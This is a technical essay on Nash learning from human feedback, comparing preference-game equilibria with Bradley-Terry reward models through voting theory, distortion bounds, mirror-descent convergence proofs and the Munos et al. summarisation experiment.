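This game is rock-paper-scissors with unequal margins of victory, where a margin is the winner's probability of being preferred minus one half. At the equilibrium, all three responses must do equally well against the mixture, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.182 between $y_2$ and $y_3$, 0.182 between $y_1$ and $y_3$, and 0.137 between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.363, 0.363 and 0.273 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$.

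If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward model instead reproduces each response's average win rate against the others. These rates are 52.3% for $y_1$, 50% for $y_3$ and 47.7% for $y_2$, which correspond to rewards of about 0.06, 0 and −0.06. A policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty always gives $y_1$, although $y_2$ wins 64% of comparisons between the two.

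If $\epsilon$ falls to −0.06, the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ swap and the policy switches to always giving $y_2$. The equilibrium moves only to about 0.303, 0.303 and 0.393.

Leaving out the KL penalty is partly responsible for the jump. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often, the policy would give $y_1$ only 3.3 times as often as $y_2$ when $\epsilon = 0.06$, and would change smoothly as $\epsilon$ passed zero. But it would still give $y_1$ more often than $y_2$, against the majority preference, because the penalty doesn't change the order of the rewards.

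### When Bradley-Terry holds but reward still misleads

Munos and colleagues also claim, without relying on cycles, that the policy with the highest average reward can lose to another policy even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. Their example has three responses with rewards $r(y_1) = 0$, $r(y_2) = \log 9 \approx 2.20$ and $r(y_3) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. An unrestricted policy should always give $y_2$, which has the highest reward and beats both of the others.

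Now suppose that the policy has to give $y_1$ exactly twice as often as $y_2$. Mixing those two responses earns an average reward of $2.20/3 \approx 0.73$, while always giving $y_3$ earns 0.69, so the mixture maximises reward. But $y_3$ beats $y_1$ with probability 2/3 and $y_2$ with probability 2/11, so it beats the mixture with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 0.505$$

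The two goals differ because rewards have no upper limit, while a response can't win more than 100% of its comparisons. The high reward of $y_2$ raises the mixture's average reward more than its chance of winning.

A strong KL penalty can have a similar effect if the reference policy gives $y_1$ twice as often as $y_2$, so the restriction is less artificial than it looks. The example proves that the best policy for one goal may not be the best for the other. The gap is only half a percentage point, so the example gives little evidence of how much this matters in practice.

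### A voting rule with several names

If the responses are candidates and the people are voters, the equilibrium policy is a voting rule that picks the winner by lottery. Swamy and colleagues trace this rule, known as a maximal lottery, to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Dudík and colleagues brought it into machine learning in 2015 as the "von Neumann winner", though Swamy and colleagues prefer the name "minimax winner".

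A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a majority vote. When one exists, the minimax winner always outputs it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle among some responses doesn't by itself make the equilibrium mixed. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy always outputs the fourth.

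Even without a Condorcet winner, the minimax winner avoids responses that are clearly worse. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If there are no ties, the minimax winner gives only responses from this set, a property known as Smith consistency. Swamy and colleagues also mention that if two populations have the same minimax winner, pooling them doesn't change it. This is useful to developers who combine datasets.

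*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that standard RLHF without a KL constraint amounts to a different voting rule, the Borda rule, which picks the response with the highest average win rate. This average depends on which other responses are in the data. For example, suppose we add an exact copy of $y_2$ to the three-group example with $\epsilon = 0.06$. The average win rates become 46.9% for $y_1$, 48.5% for each copy of $y_2$ and 56.1% for $y_3$, so the reward model now favours $y_3$. The only change to the equilibrium is that the two copies split the probability of $y_2$. Language models produce near-copies all the time, so I think this is one of the better arguments for the game.

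Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on the distribution of responses in the training data. An ideal preference model doesn't have this problem, because the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ doesn't depend on how often the pair appears. In practice, a preference model can still be inaccurate on pairs that were rare in training.

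The voting properties also survive a good deal of error in the preference model. Shi and colleagues replace the payoff $P(y \succ y')$ with $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ for some function $\Psi$, which can stand for a deliberate choice of payoff or for a model's systematic mistakes. If $\Psi$ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac{1}{2}) \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac{1}{2}) \;\text{ for } t < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

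The preference model can therefore misestimate the size of every majority, as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers and treats the two responses symmetrically. If the model's output depends on the order of the responses, the guarantee can fail.

The log-odds payoff $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$ also meets both conditions. Under the Bradley-Terry model it equals $r(y) - r(y')$, so the game reduces to maximising reward. This payoff is therefore a natural way to extend RLHF to preferences that contain cycles.

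### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. When they randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. If at least three labelers rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of a cycle among the responses is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

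They prove the same kind of result for the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight $\lambda_i$, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a Condorcet winner also shrinks towards zero as the number of responses $n$ grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labelers, and almost as fast as $1/n$ with a large fixed number of labelers.

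These theorems are weaker evidence against reward models than they appear. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $\log \lambda_i$, so the population's preferences have no cycles. Cycles appear among the labelers because their number is fixed while the number of responses grows, so some of their majorities contradict the population's preference by chance. A reward model trained on comparisons from many people could still describe the population correctly. Lasting cycles require groups that disagree systematically, as in the Condorcet paradox.

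Some evidence of preference cycles comes from outside machine learning. Munos and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues cite a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky on intransitive choices by individuals, though Munos and colleagues say the question has long been studied. For groups, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a cycle in real data.

Munos and colleagues had the language model PaLM 2 compare summaries from several trained models, and its judgements may form a cycle. PaLM 2 preferred the RLHF model to a self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model to one that averaged past policies 51.2% of the time, and the averaged model to the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. These margins are so small that the cycle may well be noise.

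A cycle between policies also wouldn't prove a cycle between responses. Suppose responses have qualities from 1 to 9 and everyone always prefers the higher number. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A reward model could represent these preferences perfectly, and the best policy would always give a response of quality 9.

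A direct test for cycles in human preferences would need many people to compare the same three responses. Telling a 60% majority from a tie takes about 100 comparisons of a pair, and a 51% majority takes about 10,000. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT could only reveal cycles that arise from combining different people's preferences, because a single person's ranking can't contain a cycle.

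### What the game adds without cycles

If there are no cycles or ties, there is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always outputs it. If the Bradley-Terry model also holds, this response has the highest reward, so RLHF without a KL penalty has the same solution as the game. In that case, the game seems more complicated than necessary.

But the Bradley-Terry model can fail even when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank three responses in the order $y_1, y_2, y_3$, and three labelers rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Response $y_3$ is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But $y_1$ has the highest average win rate, because it beats $y_2$ by five votes to none. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted reward model therefore gives $y_1$ the highest reward and predicts that it beats $y_3$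 about 58% of the time, though it actually loses 60% of the time. If the data had no comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$, the reward model would rank $y_3$ first.

$y_3$ isn't obviously the better answer. Two of the five labelers rank it last, while everyone ranks $y_1$ first or second. If a first place is worth 1 to a labeler, a second place 0.5 and a last place 0, then $y_1$ is worth 0.7 on average and $y_3$ only 0.6. The game picks $y_3$ because the majority prefers it, but in this example the reward model's choice, $y_1$, is better for the average person.

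### Majorities and average welfare

Gölz and colleagues study how far a method can fall short of the best average result. They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(y) - u(y')))$, where $\gamma$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. With $\gamma = 1$, a person choosing between responses with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and with $\gamma = 5$ more than 99% of the time.

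A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, but some loss is unavoidable because a comparison reveals little about how strongly a person feels. Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 0.2 from response A and 0.1 from B, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 1 from B. Average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.46 for B. If $\gamma = 50$, A wins about 60% of comparisons and the equilibrium policy always gives A. Inconsistent choices can help because they show that a preference is weak. If $\gamma = 10$, people who weakly prefer A often choose B, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and the policy gives B.

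The guarantee of winning half the time leads directly to a bound on distortion. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and then flattens out, so for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma(\gamma(u-v)) - 1 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,u - \big(2\sigma(\gamma)-1\big)\,v$$

Let $u$ be a person's utility from the equilibrium policy's response and $v$ their utility from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over people and responses, the left side can't be negative, because the equilibrium policy wins at least half of these comparisons. If $W$ is the equilibrium policy's average utility and $W^*$ the highest possible, it follows that

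$$\frac{W^*}{W} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2\,(2\sigma(\gamma)-1)}$$

The bound is about 1.08 for $\gamma = 1$ and 2.53 for $\gamma = 5$, and close to $\gamma/2$ when $\gamma$ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better if each person gives only one comparison. The result also holds when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, provided it is measured against the best policy within the same limit.

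RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is large, even without a KL limit. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\gamma$. These are worst cases, and RLHF does no worse on some populations, such as the five labelers.

The guarantee covers the average over everyone, so some groups can still get poor results. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility from held-out ratings. Nash learning from human feedback had an average distortion of 1.28 in its worst-served group. A method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08. Both numbers are low, but a choice between four coffees is a mild test.

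Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to averaging for a related reason. A response that some people love and others hate can have the same average win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable, and a policy that occasionally produces something catastrophic can have the same average as one that never does. They replace the average payoff with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, this improved safety without a statistically significant drop in the overall win rate.

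### Random answers

At a mixed equilibrium, the policy gives different answers to the same prompt at random, which many users would consider a defect. The equilibrium is mixed only when there is no Condorcet winner. If most people recognise the correct answer to a factual question and prefer it to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer.

Without a Condorcet winner, any fixed answer loses to some other answer by a majority. Swamy and colleagues defend randomising by arguing that it never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. This argument is reasonable for a group that uses the model many times, but weaker for someone who asks an important question once and gets an answer they dislike.

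Equilibrium probabilities are set to leave a rival no profitable reply, so they also don't measure support for each answer or represent groups in proportion to their size. In the three-group example from Munos and colleagues, $y_3$ has a probability of $1/3 - \epsilon$. This is exactly the share of group 1, which has no opinion about $y_3$ and whose only preference is for $y_2$ over $y_1$. If group 1 grows, the policy gives $y_3$ more often. Munos and colleagues consider this equilibrium better aligned with the diversity of preferences than a single answer.

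Other critics want the policy to be more random. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. Preference matching instead gives each response $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ under the Bradley-Terry model. In this example, it would give the two responses 51% and 49% of the time.

Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoffs can't, in general, make the target policy the only equilibrium. Their result covers payoffs that are a smooth function of the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, which can be inferred from comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that each response gets the same fixed payoff against itself. Some other payoffs do make the target policy an equilibrium, but they require knowing the exact target probabilities or the total number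 of possible responses. In ordinary RLHF, however, a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy gives exactly the target probabilities if the reward model is correct.

Another option is to show people several responses and let them choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) measures how often a person prefers at least one of $k$ responses to a rival's single response. Drawing the $k$ responses from the equilibrium of the two-player game can work poorly. In the 51–49 case, the equilibrium produces the same response $k$ times, so a rival that offers the other response still wins 49% of the time.

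One proposal is a game with $k+1$ players, in which a player wins if a person prefers its response to all the others. When everyone uses the same policy, each player wins with probability $1/(k+1)$ by symmetry. If that policy is an equilibrium, a player who switches to another policy wins with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. The person therefore prefers one of the $k$ samples from the equilibrium policy to any single rival response with probability at least $k/(k+1)$. This is 75% for three samples, and no method can guarantee more in general.

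## Munos et al. and Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues add RLHF's KL penalty to the preference game, which gives the game a single equilibrium, and prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to it. The proof applies to policies written out as a table of probabilities, so for language models they use an approximation. In a summarisation experiment, the best version of this approximation beat an RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons, but the two set-ups differed in too many ways for the result to show that the game was the reason.

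### The regularised game

As in RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the learned model is reliable. Developers may also want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. If $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty (the $\beta$ of the RLHF objective), the first player's payoff is

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

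Each player's payoff subtracts a penalty for its own divergence from the reference policy and adds its opponent's penalty. Adding the opponent's penalty doesn't change a player's best response, because the player has no control over it, but it makes the two payoffs sum to 1, so the game is still constant-sum.

Against a fixed opponent, a player faces the RLHF problem with its probability of winning as the reward. The exact solution of that problem therefore applies, and an equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

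$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big)$$

In RLHF this formula gives the answer directly, but here $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, so finding it takes an algorithm. Horwitz and colleagues note that economists call such a policy a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often, but not always.

To see why there is only one, suppose that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both satisfy the equation. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by $\pi(y) - \pi'(y)$ and add up over all responses. The constants $Z$ drop out, which leaves

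$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi) = \frac{1}{\tau}\big[P(\pi \succ \pi) - P(\pi \succ \pi') - P(\pi' \succ \pi) + P(\pi' \succ \pi')\big]$$

A policy beats itself half the time, and the two middle probabilities add up to 1, so the bracket is $\tfrac12 - 1 + \tfrac12 = 0$. Both divergences must then be zero, so the policies are the same. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in their proof. The players can't use two different policies at equilibrium either, because equilibria of a constant-sum game are interchangeable.

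Without the penalty, there can be infinitely many equilibria. For example, if two responses are exact copies, an equilibrium policy can split their combined probability between them in any proportion. With the penalty, the policy must split that probability in the same proportion as the reference policy.

The regularised equilibrium is no longer the minimax winner. Suppose there are two responses, people prefer the first 60% of the time, and the reference policy gives both equally often. The minimax winner always gives the first response. With $\tau = 0.1$, the regularised equilibrium favours the first response by only $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$ to 1, giving it 73% of the time. With $\tau = 0.008$, the odds are about 270,000 to 1.

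A rival can therefore beat the regularised equilibrium more than half the time, but only by moving further from the reference policy. Rearranging the equilibrium condition gives the limit:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \le \tfrac12 + \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

In the example with $\tau = 0.1$, a policy that always gives the better response wins 52.7% of the time.

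The reference policy matters in cyclic games too. Suppose that $y_2$ beats $y_1$, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$, each with probability 2/3. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3. If the reference policy gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the equilibrium probabilities are about (0.475, 0.352, 0.173) for $\tau = 0.1$ and (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) for $\tau = 0.01$.

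### One round of Nash-MD

The "MD" in Nash-MD stands for mirror descent, a gradient method that limits the size of each step by its KL divergence instead of by ordinary distance. Applied to a table of probabilities, mirror descent amounts to multiplicative weights. Nash-MD first mixes the current policy $\pi_t$ with the reference policy:

$$\tilde{\pi}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

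where $\eta$ is the step size and $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The algorithm then finds each response's probability of beating the mixture and reweights the mixture exponentially:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)\big)$$

Unlike fictitious play, which needs a record of all past policies, Nash-MD needs only the current and reference policies. This saves a lot of memory when each policy is a language model.

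Here is one round on the cyclic game, with a uniform reference policy, $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Mixture | 0.573 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Probability of beating the mixture | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| New policy | 0.573 | 0.226 | 0.201 |

The equilibrium gives each response probability one third, and its KL divergence from the policy falls from 0.145 to 0.118. All of this decrease comes from the mixing, which by itself would bring the divergence down to 0.117. The reweighting mostly moves probability around the cycle, from $y_3$ to $y_2$, and leaves the policy slightly further from the equilibrium. Without the penalty there would be no mixing, and the divergence would rise from 0.1446 to 0.1455, much as simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards in matching pennies.

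Mixing helps this much because the reference policy happens to be the equilibrium. In general, mixing alone would return the policy to the reference, and the reweighting makes the policy respond to people's preferences.

### The convergence theorem

Munos and colleagues prove that if the step size in round $t$ is $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, then after $T$ rounds

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

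This is last-iterate convergence, so developers can simply use the final policy. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

The proof follows the divergence from $\pi^*$ through one round. Mixing with the reference policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi_t) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \eta\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_t\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

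and a standard result about mirror descent covers the reweighting:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi_t) + \eta\big[\tfrac12 - P(\pi^* \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big] + 2\eta^2$$

The key step is to combine them. The penalty terms in the first inequality and the win probability in the second add up to the regularised payoff of $\pi^*$ against the mixture:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \eta\big[\tfrac12 - P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big] + 2\eta^2$$

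Since $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium, its payoff against any policy is at least one half, so the bracket can't be positive and we can drop it. Each round then multiplies the divergence by at most $1-\eta\tau$ and adds at most $2\eta^2$. With a constant step size, this only guarantees that the divergence falls to about $2\eta/\tau$, so the steps have to shrink.

The guarantee is weak when the penalty is small. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bound is $800/(T+1)$, so it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of 0.1.

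### Ordinary mirror descent

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game differs from Nash-MD in only one place. It reweights the same mixture, but by each response's probability of beating the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

In the cyclic example, this gives about (0.573, 0.228, 0.199), almost the same as Nash-MD's result. But the proof above no longer works, because the penalty terms use the mixture while the win probability uses the current policy, so they don't combine into a single payoff.

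As with other no-regret algorithms, the usual guarantee for mirror descent covers only the average policy. But Munos and colleagues mention MTPO, a 2024 algorithm with the same update, whose current policy provably converges. How fast it converges depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce. For a language model this probability is extremely small, so a bound that didn't depend on it looked like a real advantage for Nash-MD.

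A later proof removes most of that advantage. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that ordinary mirror descent satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) \quad\text{if}\quad \eta\Big(\tau + \frac{1}{4\tau}\Big) \le 1$$

The bound has no added $2\eta^2$ term, so the step size can stay constant and the divergence shrinks geometrically, whatever the smallest reference probability is. With $\tau = 0.1$, the largest allowed step is about 0.38, and 100 rounds at that step size cut the divergence by 98%. Nash-MD's bound after 100 rounds is still about 8. These figures are guarantees rather than measured speeds, so Nash-MD may do much better than its bound.

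The new proof shows that ordinary mirror descent does not cycle around the regularised equilibrium when the steps are small enough, though Horwitz and colleagues still describe it as doing so. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) also achieves geometric convergence in the same game, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several methods intended to find the equilibrium without a penalty.

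### Versions for language models

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute these updates exactly. Nash-MD-PG, where "PG" stands for policy gradient, works from samples. For each prompt, it draws a response $y$ from the current policy and a response $y'$ from an opponent, then adjusts the model's weights in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\Big(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)$$

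This makes $y$ more likely if its chance of winning exceeds one half by more than the penalty. Subtracting one half reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. The preference model supplies $P(y \succ y')$, but a person's verdict could replace it if people could compare responses during training.

The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the program mixes the two policies' probabilities for each token. The result differs from a geometric mixture of whole responses. Suppose both policies start with A or B equally often and agree on what follows A. After B, one policy continues with C 90% of the time and D 10%, and the other does the reverse. An equal mixture of whole responses starts with A 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% when mixing token by token, because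 geometric mixing gives less weight to responses on which the policies disagree. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

Nash-EMA-PG instead uses an opponent whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past weights. The idea comes from fictitious play. Earlier work on neural networks suggested that averaging weights might approximate averaging behaviour well enough.

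The convergence theorem covers neither method. It assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities and that each round solves its optimisation problem exactly, whereas Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step on a network's weights. The theorem also ties the mixing weight, the reference policy's share in the mixture, to $\eta\tau$, which shrinks towards zero, while Nash-MD-PG keeps the weight fixed. If training converges with a fixed weight, the policy is a best response to the mixture but not necessarily to itself, so the result may not be an equilibrium. A mixing weight of 0 gives pure self-play, and a weight of 1 trains a best response to the starting model.

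### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,820 human comparisons from the project *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. The preference model started as a language model prompted to choose the better of two summaries. At its best, it matched the human choice in about 78% of separate test comparisons, compared with about 76% for the reward model.

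Every policy started from the same fine-tuned model, which was also the reference policy, and trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The results against the RLHF baseline were:

| Mixing weight | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
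| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% |

The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points, so self-play and RLHF were about equal. The policy with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat every other policy in the experiment, and won 59.2% of comparisons against self-play. The Nash-EMA policies did no better than RLHF. Their latest versions won 46.8% and 32.0% of comparisons against RLHF, and their averaged versions won 47.7% and 51.0%.

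It is hard to say how much of the 59.8% is due to the mixing weight. The margin of error doesn't include differences between training runs. The win rate also drops to 51.9% at a weight of 0.25 before rising again to 56.1%, which suggests that chance in training affects the results. The 59.8% is the best of several results, which makes it more likely to be an overestimate.

The best response to the starting model did surprisingly badly. Its training may have stalled, because when a policy wins almost every comparison with a weak, fixed opponent, the comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further. Munos and colleagues suggest instead that it may have exploited flaws in the preference model. This is less likely, because it should then have scored well on the measure it trained on, the regularised preference over the starting model. It scored 93.3% on that measure, while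 every other trained policy scored at least 96.5%.

### Why the experiment doesn't rank the two approaches

Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method is better than another. RLHF used a reward model and the Nash methods used a preference model, so a difference in results could come from the quality of those models. They also did not tune each Nash method separately, and they say a proper comparison would need a larger evaluation.

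The penalty for moving away from the starting model also differed, with a weight of 0.05 in RLHF and 0.008 in the Nash methods. These weights are on different scales, because the penalty is subtracted from a reward in RLHF and from a probability in the Nash methods. When two responses are nearly tied, a small lead in reward raises the probability of winning by about a quarter as much, so RLHF's 0.05 corresponds to about 0.0125. By this rough conversion, the Nash policies were freer to move away from the starting model.

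PaLM 2 is also an imperfect substitute for human judges. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), language models that compare two responses tend to favour assertive, wordy and sycophantic ones, even when told to assess only how well each response follows the prompt. They were much less prone to this when they scored each response separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models often reversed their choice between two responses when asked again, even though they had given both nearly the same score. Random reversals push win rates towards 50%, but a consistent bias could raise the win rate of whichever policy writes in the style the judge favours.

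### Do preference models depend less on their training data?

Munos and colleagues argue that preference models depend less than reward models on which responses appear in their training data. If so, developers who keep collecting comparisons of their latest policy's responses could keep updating the same preference model, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model from scratch each time.

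Their proof about reward models applies only when no set of rewards fits people's preferences exactly. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an exact fit exists only if the log-odds of the comparisons add up to zero around every cycle of responses. Preferences can fail this test even if majority preferences form no cycle. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Both log-odds are about 1, so rewards can fit exactly only if about 88% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 80%, the best-fitting rewards depend on how often each pair appears in the data. If an exact fit exists, an ideal reward model depends on the data no more than an ideal preference model does.

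As Munos and colleagues acknowledge, their claim about preference models holds exactly only for an ideal model with unlimited data. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, bound the distance from equilibrium when the preference function has to be learned from $n$ existing comparisons. The main term in their bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the equilibrium policy and its rivals. $C$ is large when two preference functions can agree closely on the data but disagree about those policies. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that the error can shrink faster, roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but still has to assume good coverage.

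With limited data, a preference model could even be more sensitive than a reward model. For 100 responses, a reward model has to learn 99 differences in reward, while an unrestricted preference model has to learn 4,950 probabilities. A reward model can predict how A compares with C from their comparisons with B. That prediction may be wrong, but it requires less data. Neural networks reduce this difference in data requirements by generalising from similar pairs. Ye and colleagues cite a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model that performed about as well as a reward model based on a 13-billion-parameter language model.

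The summarisation results give some reason for doubt. On the regularised preference that the Nash methods trained on, self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time, but PaLM 2 preferred it only 48.9% of the time. For the policy with a mixing weight of 0.125, the figures were 76.9% and 59.8%. Part of the gap may come from the regularisation penalty or from PaLM 2's own preferences, but we would also expect such a gap if the preference model were unreliable on summaries unlike those in its training data. Munos and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would train both kinds of model on one policy's responses and then check them against human comparisons of another policy's.

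## Swamy et al. and one policy playing against itself

Munos and colleagues train a single policy, but their guarantee covers only one algorithm and depends on the KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues drop the penalty and look for the minimax winner itself, the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They prove that when any no-regret algorithm plays against itself, the average of its policies converges to the minimax winner. They run experiments on a three-option game and simulated robots. The results support the theorem when preferences are cyclic, and are more mixed when a reward model could also work.

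### The cost of a second policy

The standard way to solve a constant-sum game is to run two no-regret learners against each other. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, do this for preferences that depend only on how a task ends. They give each learner its own copy of the task. A person compares the two results, and the learner with the preferred result gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. If both learners have low regret, their average policies approach the minimax winner.

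Swamy and colleagues object that this is adversarial training, which is notoriously unstable when the players are neural networks. Two large models may also not fit in memory together. They suspect these problems are why such methods are rarely used in practice.

### Why one copy is enough

Put the payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1 by writing $u(\pi,\pi') = 2P(\pi \succ \pi') - 1$. The game is then antisymmetric, which means that swapping the policies flips the sign:

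$$u(\pi,\pi') = -u(\pi',\pi)$$

In particular, $u(\pi,\pi) = 0$, since a policy ties with itself.

The proof first shows that both players can use the same policy at equilibrium. If $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is an equilibrium, so is $(\pi_2,\pi_1)$, because the two roles are identical. Equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so combining the first player's policy from $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ with the second player's policy from $(\pi_2,\pi_1)$ gives another equilibrium, $(\pi_1,\pi_1)$.

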